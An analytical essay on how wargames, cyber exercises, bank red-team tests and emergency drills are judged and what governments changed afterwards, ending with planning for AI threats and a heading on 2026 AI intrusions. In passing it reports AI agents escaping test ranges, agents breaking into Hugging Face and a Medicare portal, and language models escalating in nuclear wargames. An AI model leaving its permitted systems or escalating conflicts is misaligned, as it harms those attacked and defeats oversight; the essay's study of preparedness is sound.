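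The oldest method of adjudication is a set of fixed rules. In the 1820s, Prussian officers looked up the odds of an attack in a table and rolled dice for the result. The three-token margin in CSIS's Red Kraken game is a modern rule of this kind. Anyone can check such rules and play the same game again, but the rules don't cover moves that the designer never thought of.

By the 1870s, some Prussian officers had tired of the tables and let an experienced umpire decide instead. An umpire can judge an unexpected move on its merits, but can also refuse to believe that it would work. In May 1942, the Japanese navy rehearsed its attack on Midway. As the naval aviator Mitsuo Fuchida later told it, the dice gave American land-based bombers nine hits, enough to sink two Japanese carriers. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, running the game, cut the hits to three, which saved one carrier, and the other later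 returned to play. Ugaki had some justification, since bombers based on Midway hit no carriers in the real battle that June. But aircraft from American carriers sank four Japanese carriers, and he had removed a result that might have made his officers plan for such a loss.

A computer model can follow thousands of units at once and apply the same formula to all of them. Somebody still has to choose the formula. Suppose that n missiles attack a fleet whose defences stop a share q of them. A simple model gives:

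hits = n × (1 − q)

A more careful model recognises that the fleet can engage only c missiles at a time:

hits = n − q × min(n, c)

With invented values of 0.9 for q and 40 for c, both formulas give 4 hits from 40 missiles. From 100 missiles, the simple model gives 10 hits and the model that includes c gives 64. A designer who checked the simple model only against small attacks would find nothing wrong with it. The same choice arises in a cyber exercise, where analysts might handle 90 per cent of the alerts they have time to read and none of the rest.

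Assumptions can also decide a result before play starts. War on the Rocks describes Unified Vision 2001, a US military game in which Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the opposing side. The controllers assumed that future sensors would find his deeply buried missiles, so they told him that the United States had destroyed all 21, although the American commander had never known where they were. US Joint Forces Command, which ran the game, then told Congress that the game had corroborated the new way of fighting it was meant to examine.

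### Millennium Challenge 2002

A year later, the command tested its ideas in a far larger event, with Van Riper again on the opposing side. Millennium Challenge 2002 ran from 24 July to 15 August and involved 13,500 service members, live ships and aircraft, and 42 linked simulation programs. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls it the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". The main concept was that American forces could win quickly by combining military, diplomatic, economic and information measures. They would predict the enemy's reactions with the help of a database that treated it as a set of connected systems.

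The game was set in 2007. Van Riper commanded "Red" against the American "Blue" force, playing a rogue general who controlled the south of a Middle Eastern country. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World naval developments war game raises questions* (2002) identified the country as Iran, though its regime apparently behaved more like Iraq's.

Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, explains why he attacked first. The United States had publicly adopted a policy of pre-emption, moved warships into the Gulf and sent him demands that expired on 27 July. He had tried twice to open talks. On 26 July he rehearsed an air attack with about two thirds of the planned aircraft, and Blue, the American side, didn't react. When more American amphibious ships came through the straits early the next morning, he launched a combined surface, air and missile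 attack on the fleet. His side, Red, had kept its messages from being intercepted by sending its most sensitive orders by courier and signalling to aircraft with flashing lights.

Accounts differ on how much of the fleet Van Riper sank. Popular versions usually say 16 ships, and National Security Archive's *Rigged war game exposed US vulnerability low tech warfare* (2024) says Red defeated the battle group in ten minutes. Van Riper compares two assessments. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare examined the simulated hits and judged that the losses included several major warships and four amphibious ships. The group controlling the event ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or amphibious ship. Van Riper says the group reached this figure by asking how few ships Blue needed to continue.

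The retired officer later revised his assessment because the models had wrongly prevented Blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles. He removed every hit by an air-launched missile, which saved only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*.

At a Pentagon briefing in September, a reporter said Van Riper had attributed most of the naval losses to cruise missiles. Van Riper judged that small boats, fishing vessels and captured freighters had minimal effects, and said the controllers didn't let him fire missiles from merchant ships before play began. His account gives a different impression from the National Security Archive's, which describes attacks from commercial ships and other unconventional means, and from the popular memory of the attack as a victory for low technology. If cruise missiles did cause most of the losses, Blue's main problem may have been the number of weapons arriving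 at once. A defender facing thousands of AI agents would have to worry about a similar problem.

### The restart and the argument over it

The controllers kept most of the fleet in play. Red already faced several restrictions. For example, it couldn't start major attacks between nine at night and nine in the morning, because Blue didn't have enough staff to play around the clock. From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave instructions to his chief of staff. That day, Red's units received messages listing which air-defence radars to switch on so that Blue could strike them before its landings. If that failed, the plan was to turn the defences off.

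The controllers scripted more of the event in August. Blue found that it lacked the forces to take four defended islands, so the controllers had the defenders of two surrender. Blue also couldn't find Van Riper's character in the simulation. From 5 August, the controllers scripted his location every day until a planned raid killed him on 9 August. Blue also used 67 more missile interceptors than it could have had, even if the first 50 had arrived a year ahead of schedule. Van Riper concluded that the outcome had been fixed by 31 July at the latest, and that the command could credibly present the event only as training.

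The organisers gave their side in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), the transcript of the September briefing. General William Kernan, who led Joint Forces Command, agreed that Red had sunk the fleet. But he had live troops to land, transport aircraft for only 36 hours and about 17 days for the whole event. Van Riper wanted to use chemical weapons, which in a real war would have made Blue wait or land elsewhere. Kernan didn't allow it because he had no spare days or other training areas.

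Kernan also disputed the losses. The simulation copied the positions of real ships, which had to stay within permitted sea lanes, so the simulated fleet was close to shore instead of over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defence systems because the systems were firing at civilian traffic. These are good reasons not to use the losses as a forecast. The retired officer's revision dealt with one fault in the defences, but apparently not with the ships' positions.

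Restarting was also reasonable, since sending 13,500 people home after a few days would have wasted their training. But the later landing succeeded after the organisers had told Red to expose its radars, so although it was good practice for the troops, it was very weak evidence that the concept works against an enemy who is trying to win.

The opening attack still gave the organisers a finding that doesn't depend on how many ships sank. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment, knew both sides' plans and watched to see whether Blue would notice the danger. Blue's commander sensed an attack coming, but his staff, who were relying on the new database, did not. Cash said the database had "obviously" failed.

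The two sides also disagreed less about the concepts than their quarrel suggests. Kernan was ready to recommend only two of the four main concepts. Van Riper said he hadn't seen the benefits of the other two, the database and the combined use of military and other measures. Kernan still believed in both and wanted to develop them further. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* notes that no concept received a failing grade, which led some people to ask whether the event had been demanding enough.

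The Defense Science Board's *Phase I Report of the DSB Task Force on Joint Experimentation* (2003), an outside review, examined the results as the command presented them, but not the design of the event. The reviewers praised a small standing headquarters team that had quickly helped an Army headquarters run a joint operation. They complained that the command hadn't separated what happened from its own interpretations, and they couldn't tell how far Red could threaten Blue's access to the region. They recommended aggressive, competent red teams at every stage of testing.

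A report on a restarted game could list the model's result, the umpires' ruling and the reason for any difference. Van Riper did something close to this for each ship in his report, but the public couldn't read it until 2024, eleven years after Nate Jones of the National Security Archive asked the government to declassify it.

### Live exercises without AI attackers

Umpires have less to decide in a live cyber exercise, because an attack on a replica network either works or doesn't. The organisers still choose who attacks, how often and with what tools.

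NATO's Cyber Coalition 2026, which ended in early December, lasted seven days. The Irish Times (2026) reports that about 1,800 people from 29 NATO members and five partner states took part. About 200 exercise leaders were in Tallinn, and most of the others took part from their home countries. UNN's *NATO engages OpenAI and Microsoft amid cyber threats from Russia and China* (2026) gives a total of about 1,300 participants, while La Nouvelle Tribune's *Guerre hybride* (2026) gives more than 2,000.

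In earlier years, the teams in NATO's cyber exercise defended an imaginary ally, but this time they defended digital versions of their own countries. LB.ua's *НАТО провів свої наймасштабніші кібернавчання* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report, says the attackers cut power, disrupted aviation and blocked railways in the Balkans and eastern Europe to stop troops from moving. Alan Sewell, one of the lead planners, said NATO has a serious problem if the electricity fails and the trains stop in member countries. The organisers didn't name Russia as the enemy, but the attackers used methods typical of its intelligence services.

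Planners wrote broad storylines, and each country adapted them to its own systems. Ireland chose to focus on energy and brought in 18 people from ESB, its main electricity company. This let the electricity staff practise with the soldiers they would work with in a real emergency, which would be harder to do in an exercise about an invented country. One of Ireland's two teams lost control of the virtual grid for 10 or 15 minutes, and the other kept control throughout.

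The red team consisted of human hackers. "At the moment, we don't use AI within the exercise," Sewell told The Irish Times, which reports that security and ethical concerns made the planners hesitate. It doesn't specify those concerns, but one possibility is that an agent with real hacking skills might leave the range, as agents did in several model tests in 2026. Another is that a commercial model might expose details of how countries run their power grids. An exercise director can also be fairly confident that a human attacker will stop when told to.

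Leaving AI out did limit what the defenders could learn about the pace of attacks. In the same week, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber and digital transformation, said the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it could shrink from years to hours or even minutes. Suppose a team needs 15 minutes to recover from each successful attack. The grid would run for 45 minutes of every hour if one attack succeeded per hour, but it would never run if one succeeded every 15 minutes. A team that recovered once in 15 minutes has shown it can recover, but not that it could keep the grid running under the faster attacks.

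Planners could test this without an AI agent by recording the human team's attacks and replaying them at five or ten times the speed, or by having simple programs launch known attacks in large numbers. A script can't adapt as an agent might, but it can overload a team, and the organisers know exactly what it will do.

NATO has used AI in other exercises. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, a three-day exercise in Bydgoszcz, Poland, in June combined cyberattacks with AI-generated disinformation. The teams protected critical systems in two of the three scenarios. am.ee's *Algas maailma suurim kübermäng Locked Shields, kus kaalul on riikide ellujäämine* (2026) says attackers in April's Locked Shields used AI tools to look for weaknesses while defenders used them to spot unusual activity. It doesn't say how many of the roughly 8,000 attacks involved AI, so the use could have been trivial or extensive.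 At Crossed Swords 2026, an exercise that trains attackers, participants reportedly built their own AI agents. If so, NATO's cyber specialists are already gaining experience that Cyber Coalition's planners could use.

Defenders may soon depend on AI too. NATO is working with OpenAI to find software flaws and respond to incidents faster, according to UNN. In The Brussels Times' *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify* (2026), Ellermann-Kingombe calls for allies to be able to withstand disruption to their AI tools. An exercise could test that by cutting off the tools halfway through, but Cyber Coalition couldn't do this while it left AI out.

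### Attacks on banks' working systems

Financial regulators go further than NATO and have testers attack real networks. The Bank of England introduced a scheme called CBEST in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar one, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes such tests compulsory for banks and other financial firms that regulators select. The details differ, but a test generally follows these steps:

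1. The bank and the authorities agree which important services to test, such as payments. Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test.
2. An intelligence company studies who might attack this particular bank and how. The control team uses its findings to choose scenarios, at least three of them under the EU rules.
3. Testers spend weeks or months attacking the bank's live systems while its defenders believe that any intrusion is real. The EU rules require at least 12 weeks.
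4. The testers and defenders compare their records and go back over the attack together.
5. The bank writes a plan to repair the weaknesses, and the authorities follow its progress.

These tests need fewer assumptions than any game because attacks succeed or fail on the real network, and the real night shift decides whether to wake anyone up. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a password, so that they can try the later stages of the attack. This resembles refloating a fleet, but it does little harm as long as the report records where the testers needed help.

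The testers work on systems that the bank's customers are using, so they can show that they reached the payment system but can't shut it down to see how long recovery takes. They are also a single team trying to stay hidden, so the test doesn't show what would happen if hundreds of intruders attacked at once. Because the scenarios rely on intelligence about known attackers, a new kind of attacker may not appear in them until it has attacked someone.

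DORA requires a full test at least every three years, though regulators can ask a firm to test more or less often. All but the very smallest firms must also run simpler tests on important systems every year. UK regulators decide which firms should take a CBEST test and when. AI models' time horizon on cyber tasks would grow about 23-fold over three years at AISI's slower estimated rate, and about 200-fold at its faster one. That extrapolation is too long to plan around, but a bank that waits three years will face different attackers at the second test.

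A bank that discovered the testers four days into the 12 weeks would have done well, because most of the attack was still to come. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest simulated network took 15.4 hours, and against an attacker that fast the same bank would have been more than three days late. A useful test report would therefore give the time the bank took to notice and contain the intrusion, as well as whether it did so before the test ended.

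Adding short tests between full ones makes more sense than running the full test every year, because planning, attacking and following up can take most of a year and experienced testers are scarce. Some findings also last longer than others. New software can make a list of flaws obsolete within months, but a bank whose staff were afraid to disconnect a server at night may well have the same problem two years later. For a short test, the bank could repeat an old attack after a major software change and time the response. AI agents could make these tests cheaper, though a bank should run the agents only on a copy of its network until it can be sure they will stay within the systems it assigns them.

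### Wargames that language models play

Joint Forces Command could run its $250 million event only once, but researchers can repeat a game many times if language models play every side. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

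Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

Threats more often provoked escalation than compliance. The models seemed to show little of the reluctance to use nuclear weapons that scholars call the nuclear taboo, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model conceded or withdrew, even under severe pressure, though they sometimes reduced the violence. But every game produced a winner, and 86 per cent ended in a knockout. Scoring that always produces a winner may discourage compromise, so the rules could partly explain the lack of concessions.

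Deadlines appeared to matter a lot. Claude won all of its games against the other models when there was no deadline, but only a third when there was one. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 per cent of those with one. These percentages come from very few games, and Claude's overall record of 8 wins in 12 is consistent with a true win rate between 35 and 90 per cent. Payne's comparison between the two models rests on six games, of which Claude won the three without a deadline and lost the three with one. This reversal deserves a larger test, particularly because the crises also differed in other ways.

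In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had found similar aggression in older models. They had five models each run simulations of eight imaginary countries, ten times in each of three scenarios. All five showed some tendency to escalate, often unpredictably. A separate language model acted as umpire and described the consequences of the countries' actions. Using a model as umpire makes games easy to repeat, but it may make the same mistakes about how wars work as the models playing the countries, and then nothing in the game will correct them.

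The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts. The experts worked in teams to respond to a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and the models simulated the decisions of such teams. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but differed in many individual actions. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was worded. Telling a model that its players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to its choices. When the models simulated discussions within a team, the players were implausibly agreeable.

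That last result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace a cabinet with models. A simulated cabinet that agrees too readily would skip the kind of argument that delayed officials in RAND's European exercises, and make the government look faster than it is.

More repetitions don't fix such a problem. If a researcher uses models to estimate how people would behave, the expected squared error is:

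error² = bias² + variance / number of runs

Here, bias is the difference between the model's average behaviour and people's. Suppose a model escalates in 60 per cent of runs, while real officials would do so 30 per cent of the time. Increasing the number of runs from 100 to 10,000 cuts the margin of error on the model's figure from about 10 percentage points to about 1, which makes the estimate look precise even though it is still 30 points too high. Payne likewise argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

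The models in these games may not resemble AI systems in real use either. A model that is told it leads a nuclear power and picks an action from a list is in a very different position from an agent with tools, limited permissions and a supervisor. The model may also treat the crisis as fiction. Payne's results are a good reason to test a military advisory system for escalation before anyone relies on it, but the test should use the actual system with the instructions and information it would have when deployed.

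Designers can already use models to look for faults in a game. They could run it with models several hundred times and check which moves win most often. If one tactic nearly always wins because of a scoring rule, as may have happened in Red Kraken, they can change the rule before people play.

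## What institutions change after an exercise

An exercise can expose a serious weakness without leading to any change, because someone still has to pay for the fix and finish it before a crisis comes. Most research on whether exercises work comes from health care and disaster relief. Some governments have also faced the kind of crisis they had just rehearsed, and official inquiries then examined what they had done between the exercise and the crisis.

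### What researchers have measured

In 2017, Elena Skryabina and colleagues published a scoping review, a survey of the available research, on health emergency exercises. A later review, *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, screened 86 studies from it and 353 search results, and kept 15. It selected studies for advice that public health agencies could use, so those it excluded weren't necessarily poor. But some of those it kept rest on weak evidence. One drew lessons from 31 tabletop exercises that RAND ran with US health departments, using participants' self-evaluations, debriefs and after-action reports. *Developing and psychometric testing of the evaluation tool for disaster exercises design* found that only ten of the 123 promising papers read in full reported an evaluation of a health exercise.

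Confidence is the easiest change to measure. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* describes a pandemic exercise after which more than 85 per cent of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a future health emergency. They may have been right, but an exercise can also raise confidence without changing what a team can do. An exercise that exposes a dangerous gap might be more useful even if it lowers confidence.

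Tests of knowledge and skill are more informative. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises in emergencies* cites a study in which Syahirul Alim and colleagues tested participants before and after training and scored them with a checklist during disaster exercises, though those scores still only measure performance in a drill.

Evidence from real emergencies is scarce. For *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response to a mass casualty terrorist incident* (2020), Skryabina, Betts and colleagues surveyed and interviewed healthcare staff who had responded to the Manchester Arena bombing of May 2017. The results depend on the staff's own judgement of whether the exercises had helped.

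The public inquiry into the Manchester Arena bombing could compare the response with a May 2016 exercise in which the city's emergency services practised for a terrorist attack on a shopping centre. In the exercise, the police force duty officer had too much to do, and communication with the fire service suffered. On the night of the bombing, the officer in that post again had too much to do, and fire crews took more than two hours to reach the arena. A plan for AI attacks that sends every decision through one duty officer would have the same weakness.

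### Hurricane Pam and Katrina

In September 1998, Hurricane Georges turned away from New Orleans at the last moment. Louisiana officials started planning for a direct hit, and in August 2000 they asked FEMA, the federal emergency agency, for money. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of a US Senate committee's report on Hurricane Katrina, describes the budget problems and disputes that followed. The money arrived in March 2004, and the officials had to spend it by the end of September.

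In July 2004, more than 300 people spent eight days on an exercise about an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, the storm flooded New Orleans, killed 67,000 people and left 200,000 to 300,000 in need of evacuation after landfall. Planners normally write a plan and then test it, but these planners had so little time that they ran the exercise first and wrote the plan from the results. Within two weeks of the last workshop, the contractor had produced a 120-page draft plan.

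The draft had large gaps. FEMA had found the original proposal too expensive, so state officials dropped six of its 14 topics, including evacuation before the storm, which other plans covered. The organisers postponed a follow-up session in September 2004 because FEMA couldn't find $15,000 for travel. When participants discussed transport in July 2005, they judged the bus planning less than 10 per cent complete. They wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before landfall. New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers.

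The planners also hadn't settled how many buses they needed. A FEMA transport official, told to plan for 75,000 evacuees a day for ten days, had asked for 5,000 buses a day. If a bus holds 50 people, 600 buses would each have to make two and a half full trips a day to move 75,000 people, on roads that might be under water. But the planners had at least estimated the work in numbers that someone could check, which most AI exercises don't do.

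Katrina made landfall on 29 August 2005. Two days earlier, the contractor had rushed out a draft transport plan, and FEMA had warned in its briefing slides that the storm could be worse than Pam. No level of government had arranged the buses. Estimates of the death toll range from about 1,400 to 1,800, far fewer than in the scenario, partly because most residents had left beforehand. But the flooding, the stranded residents and the hospitals without power matched the scenario.

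The rehearsal did help with rescue and medical care. Under the draft plan, rescue crews would drop people on nearby high ground, and others would take them to temporary medical centres. Planners refined the medical part at a workshop that ended five days before landfall. During the flood, crews rescued thousands of people and took some to two of the three centres the planners had proposed. The Senate investigators called this approach crucial to providing medical care once the hospitals were full. The approach failed where it depended on buses, and crews left many people on dry ground for days without food or water.

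Some of the praise for the exercise comes from interested parties. The head of the company that FEMA paid to run it told the Senate that it had saved lives. Eric Tolbert, FEMA's former head of response, also thought it had improved the response, but he had funded it from his own budget. The medical centres are better evidence, because they show officials using an idea from the plan, although nobody knows how many more people would have died without the centres.

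The Senate committee concluded in its full report, *Hurricane Katrina*, that officials had used parts of the unfinished plans with some success but had neglected many of the exercise's warnings. A House Select Committee judged the overall response more harshly, writing that "Category 5 needs elicited a Category 1 response".

### Exercise Cygnus and COVID-19

The UK tested its plans for an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, from 18 to 20 October 2016. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) describes a disease that affects up to half the population and could cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. More than 950 people took part, mostly from their usual workplaces. They included staff from government departments, the health service, eight local emergency partnerships and six prisons. Ministers and officials held four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's emergency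 committee.

Public Health England judged that the country had a sound command structure, but its plans and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Some plans relied on organisations that no longer existed, and some procedures were known only to staff who had worked through the 2009 swine flu pandemic and were now leaving. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that social care could support them.

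Exercise Cygnus produced 22 recommendations. According to the UK government's *About Exercise Cygnus*, ministers accepted all of them and officials had "taken forward" actions on each. That included unfinished work, and evidence to the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic showed that officials had completed only eight recommendations by the time COVID-19 arrived. They had put much of the work on hold to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. The exercise also led to a draft emergency law, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act that Parliament passed within a week in March 2020.

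Councils arrange much of England's social care, so they had a strong reason to press for the remaining work. But the inquiry heard that central government had kept the lessons of Cygnus from local government, according to The MJ, a magazine for council managers. The Guardian published a leaked copy of the report in May 2020, but the government didn't publish it until that autumn, four years after the exercise.

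In *Module 1*, the inquiry's first report, Hallett (2024) concluded that the UK was "ill prepared" for any catastrophic emergency, although many people had considered it one of the best-prepared countries in the world. She also found that officials had not assessed the side effects of measures such as lockdowns in advance. Cygnus had tested whether public services could cope with the disease, but the country also had to cope with the effects of the response. GDP fell by 25 per cent between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown.

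### Crimson Contagion and COVID-19

From 13 to 16 August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran an influenza exercise called Crimson Contagion with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, a new virus spreads from China and reaches Chicago. Forecasters expect it to make 110 million Americans ill, put 7.7 million in hospital and kill 586,000.

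HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no power to assign tasks to other departments and not enough money to pay for their help. It would also need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other medical supplies. The United States couldn't make enough masks, needles or syringes, and other countries would be competing for imports. HHS and FEMA stored their information in separate systems and each briefed the White House, so participants didn't know which briefing was the official one.

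The exercise ended about five months before the United States confirmed its first case of COVID-19 in January 2020, and HHS's report is dated that same month. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021) that neither HHS nor FEMA had acted on the exercise's findings before the pandemic. HHS officials explained that they had been too busy responding to the pandemic.

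No department could have built a mask industry in five months, but one could have decided who was in charge. Officials were again confused about which agency was leading when the first flight of Americans evacuated from Wuhan arrived at its quarantine site. HHS had not included evacuation flights in Crimson Contagion.

GAO also identified 74 federal exercises on biological threats between 2009 and 2019, and studied 19 after-action reports from exercises and real outbreaks in detail. Of the 155 problems that involved more than one department, 106 concerned coordination or sharing information, and similar problems appeared during COVID-19. GAO could not obtain an after-action report or similar record for 32 of the 74 exercises, in some cases because the agency hadn't written one.

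Agencies may have acted on some lessons despite these figures. GAO didn't check what had happened to each recommendation, and homeland-security officials told it that preparedness had improved steadily since 2009. HSGAC (2022), a review by the Democratic majority on the Senate's homeland-security committee, blamed both long-standing planning failures and the Trump administration's early response, which it said did not reflect how severe the crisis was. The majority had a political interest in criticizing the administration, but better plans would not have helped much if leaders had been slow to use them.

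### Unfinished repairs and wrong scenarios

The table separates weaknesses that officials had found but not fixed from parts of the crisis that they hadn't rehearsed.

| Exercise | Time until the real event | Known weakness that remained | What the exercise left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Pam | 13 months | No buses or drivers for stranded people | Evacuation before landfall |
| Exercise Cygnus | 39 months | Too little capacity in social care | The first six weeks of the response |
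| Crimson Contagion | 5 months | No clear power to direct other departments | The first 47 days, and flights home from abroad |

Having more time to act on an exercise didn't guarantee more progress. The UK had almost eight times as long after Cygnus as the US had after Crimson Contagion, but it completed barely a third of the Cygnus recommendations.

The popular explanation that governments had prepared for influenza and got a coronavirus accounts for only some of the failures of 2020. Mengesha and colleagues note that influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and that planners failed to anticipate a disease that people could spread without symptoms. This helps explain why the UK was slow to organise mass testing, but not the shortages of masks or social care, which would also have mattered in an influenza pandemic.

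Both countries had also rehearsed diseases other than influenza. Of the 71 US exercises whose scenarios GAO could identify, 22 involved a natural influenza outbreak and 13 involved another natural human disease. At Exercise Alice in February 2016, UK officials discussed an outbreak of MERS, a different coronavirus, and asked for a plan that compared quarantine with self-isolation. Rehearsing the right kind of disease therefore does not ensure that a government will be prepared for it.

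The starting point of the two pandemic exercises may have mattered as much as the choice of virus. Cygnus opened in the seventh week of the UK's response, and Crimson Contagion opened 47 days after the first US case. Participants practised coping with a disease that was already widespread, so they didn't have to decide how to contain it. If infections double every four days, they grow more than 3,000-fold in 47 days. RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario also begins after a huge attack, when the best chance to stop the AI agents may already have passed.

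The UK has since changed how it runs exercises. Exercise Pegasus, a national pandemic exercise in autumn 2025, included the emergence and containment of a new disease. REHIS, Scotland's environmental health institute, lists among Hallett's recommendations a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent statutory body responsible for preparedness. To reduce the risk of finding the same problem each time, such a body could begin each exercise by asking departments which findings from the last one remain open, who is responsible for them and when the work will be finished.

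### CISA's AI playbook

CISA went further than most by turning the lessons of its AI exercises into a written procedure. It held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents, in June and September 2024. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains that companies, federal agencies and foreign partners discussed how they would share information about a cyber incident involving a system that uses AI. In the second exercise, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested a draft playbook.

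CISA published the finished version, the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, in January 2025, about seven months after the first exercise. It explains what companies should report and how CISA can share it, but reporting is voluntary. Companies that report rely on legal protections in a 2015 law, which lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress temporarily renewed it. During those weeks, a company's lawyers might reasonably have advised it to share less, even with the playbook in place.

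There is much less evidence about what happened to the playbook afterwards. CISA's account of the series covers only the two exercises and mentions no later test or revision of the finished playbook, and no real incident in which anyone used it. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for CISA's general incident-response playbooks to cover AI systems. This suggests officials still saw a gap in the government's procedures, but it isn't evidence that anyone revised the collaboration playbook.

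CISA wrote the playbook before any model had broken into a network as well defended as AISI's Zero Energy range. CISA could test whether the procedure still works by asking companies to send 200 simulated reports in one day, including some that are false or duplicated, and timing how long staff take to warn the right people.

### Planning for capabilities

An exercise usually prepares people for one crisis that the organisers consider likely or instructive. In capability-based planning, planners start with many different crises and work out what a government would need to be able to do in them. The defence and homeland-security sectors have used this approach for decades. In a summer 2026 pilot, Mengesha and colleagues applied it to four classes of AI threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats.

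The method has five steps:

1. **Choose the scenarios.** For each class, the planners pick three features that can each take two values, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. For cyber threats, they ask whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many people have access to the AI, and whether it acts alone or needs human approval.
2. **List the capabilities.** Each capability combines an action with a target, such as containing an AI model's deployment. The pilot lists 65.
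3. **Apply three yes/no gates.** The raters ask whether a scenario calls for the capability, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it.
4. **Rate the effects.** They rate effectiveness and harmful side effects on scales from 1 to 3, and give reasons before scores.
5. **Apply a decision rule.** The government chooses what it values most, and the rule shows which capabilities qualify.

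Under the "no-regret" rule, for example, a capability's score is:

score = (scenarios where A = 1, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2) / all scenarios

A is 1 if the scenario calls for the capability, E is its effectiveness and X is its side effects. In an invented example, a government considers eight scenarios. A power to shut down rented computers is relevant in six, useful in five of those, and too harmful to others in one of the five, so it scores 4/8, or 50 per cent. A "decisive" rule would count only scenarios where E is 3, meaning that using the capability changes the course of the crisis.

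In the pilot, the choice of rule usually made little difference. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most rules. Officials who disagree about how much risk to accept could therefore agree to start with these measures, for example by naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis. But mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing an AI model's deployment.

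The raters also judged that a government would have to prepare almost all of the rated capabilities in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so a government that had 11 of them might still fail. Biological and cyber threats looked somewhat easier to handle because existing institutions could carry out part of the response. If-then commitments can settle who should act when a model crosses a threshold, and this method shows whether those responsible would have the means to act.

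The results only illustrate the method. The researchers rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and assigned the ratings themselves. The number of scenarios is also inconsistent. Eight in each of four classes should make 32, but the paper describes the full table as 65 capabilities by 28 scenarios. The published percentages fit 28, since one scenario in 28 is 4 per cent and nine are 32 per cent. Filling that table would take 1,820 assessments, even with only one person rating each entry.

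Whoever chooses the scenarios can also bias the results. US planners derived a national list of capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, and kept using those scenarios long after the threats had changed. Mengesha and colleagues state which features they chose so that others can challenge them, but a different team might choose different ones.

The yes/no gates don't measure how much a government can do. A government that can disconnect a single data centre overnight gets the same "yes" as one that can disconnect 50. The researchers leave auditing such resources to later work. Planners could close part of this gap by defining each capability with numbers, such as "disconnect 50 data centres within six hours", and testing it in a drill. The method also doesn't cover when to start building a capability, so a government would still need thresholds and an estimate of its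 response lead time.

Capability-based planning helps more when planners choose the wrong scenario than when institutions fail to fix known problems. Pandemic planners who varied whether people could spread a disease without symptoms would have had a reason to ask about mass testing. But Louisiana officials already knew they needed buses, and British officials already had 22 recommendations. Identifying more needs would not have given them the money or staff to meet the ones they knew about.

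### The UK's National Capabilities Assessment

The UK government has started to check its own capabilities across all kinds of emergency. Mengesha and colleagues report that its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities and, for the first time, included a red team. The Cabinet Office led the work with support from the Government Office for Science. The assessment should be a better guide to what the UK can do than the pilot, which assumes a generally competent government rather than examining a real one.

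The assessment lacks a set of AI scenarios, which the pilot could provide. The UK's risk register treats AI as a long-term pressure rather than a possible sudden emergency. The security assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and those that officials think less likely than one in 100,000 a year. Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out what all departments would need in an AI crisis. Without one, the government could confirm that its repair crews can restore power after a storm but never check whether they could repair 20 substations that AI agents had attacked on the same night.

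## The AI incidents of 2026 as a test of preparation

In 2026, several institutions faced real intrusions involving AI agents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Hackers also stole data from South Korean financial firms, at least partly with AI tools. The public accounts contain enough dates to estimate how long each institution took to notice an intrusion, identify who was behind it, tell the people affected and respond.

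### The attack on Hugging Face

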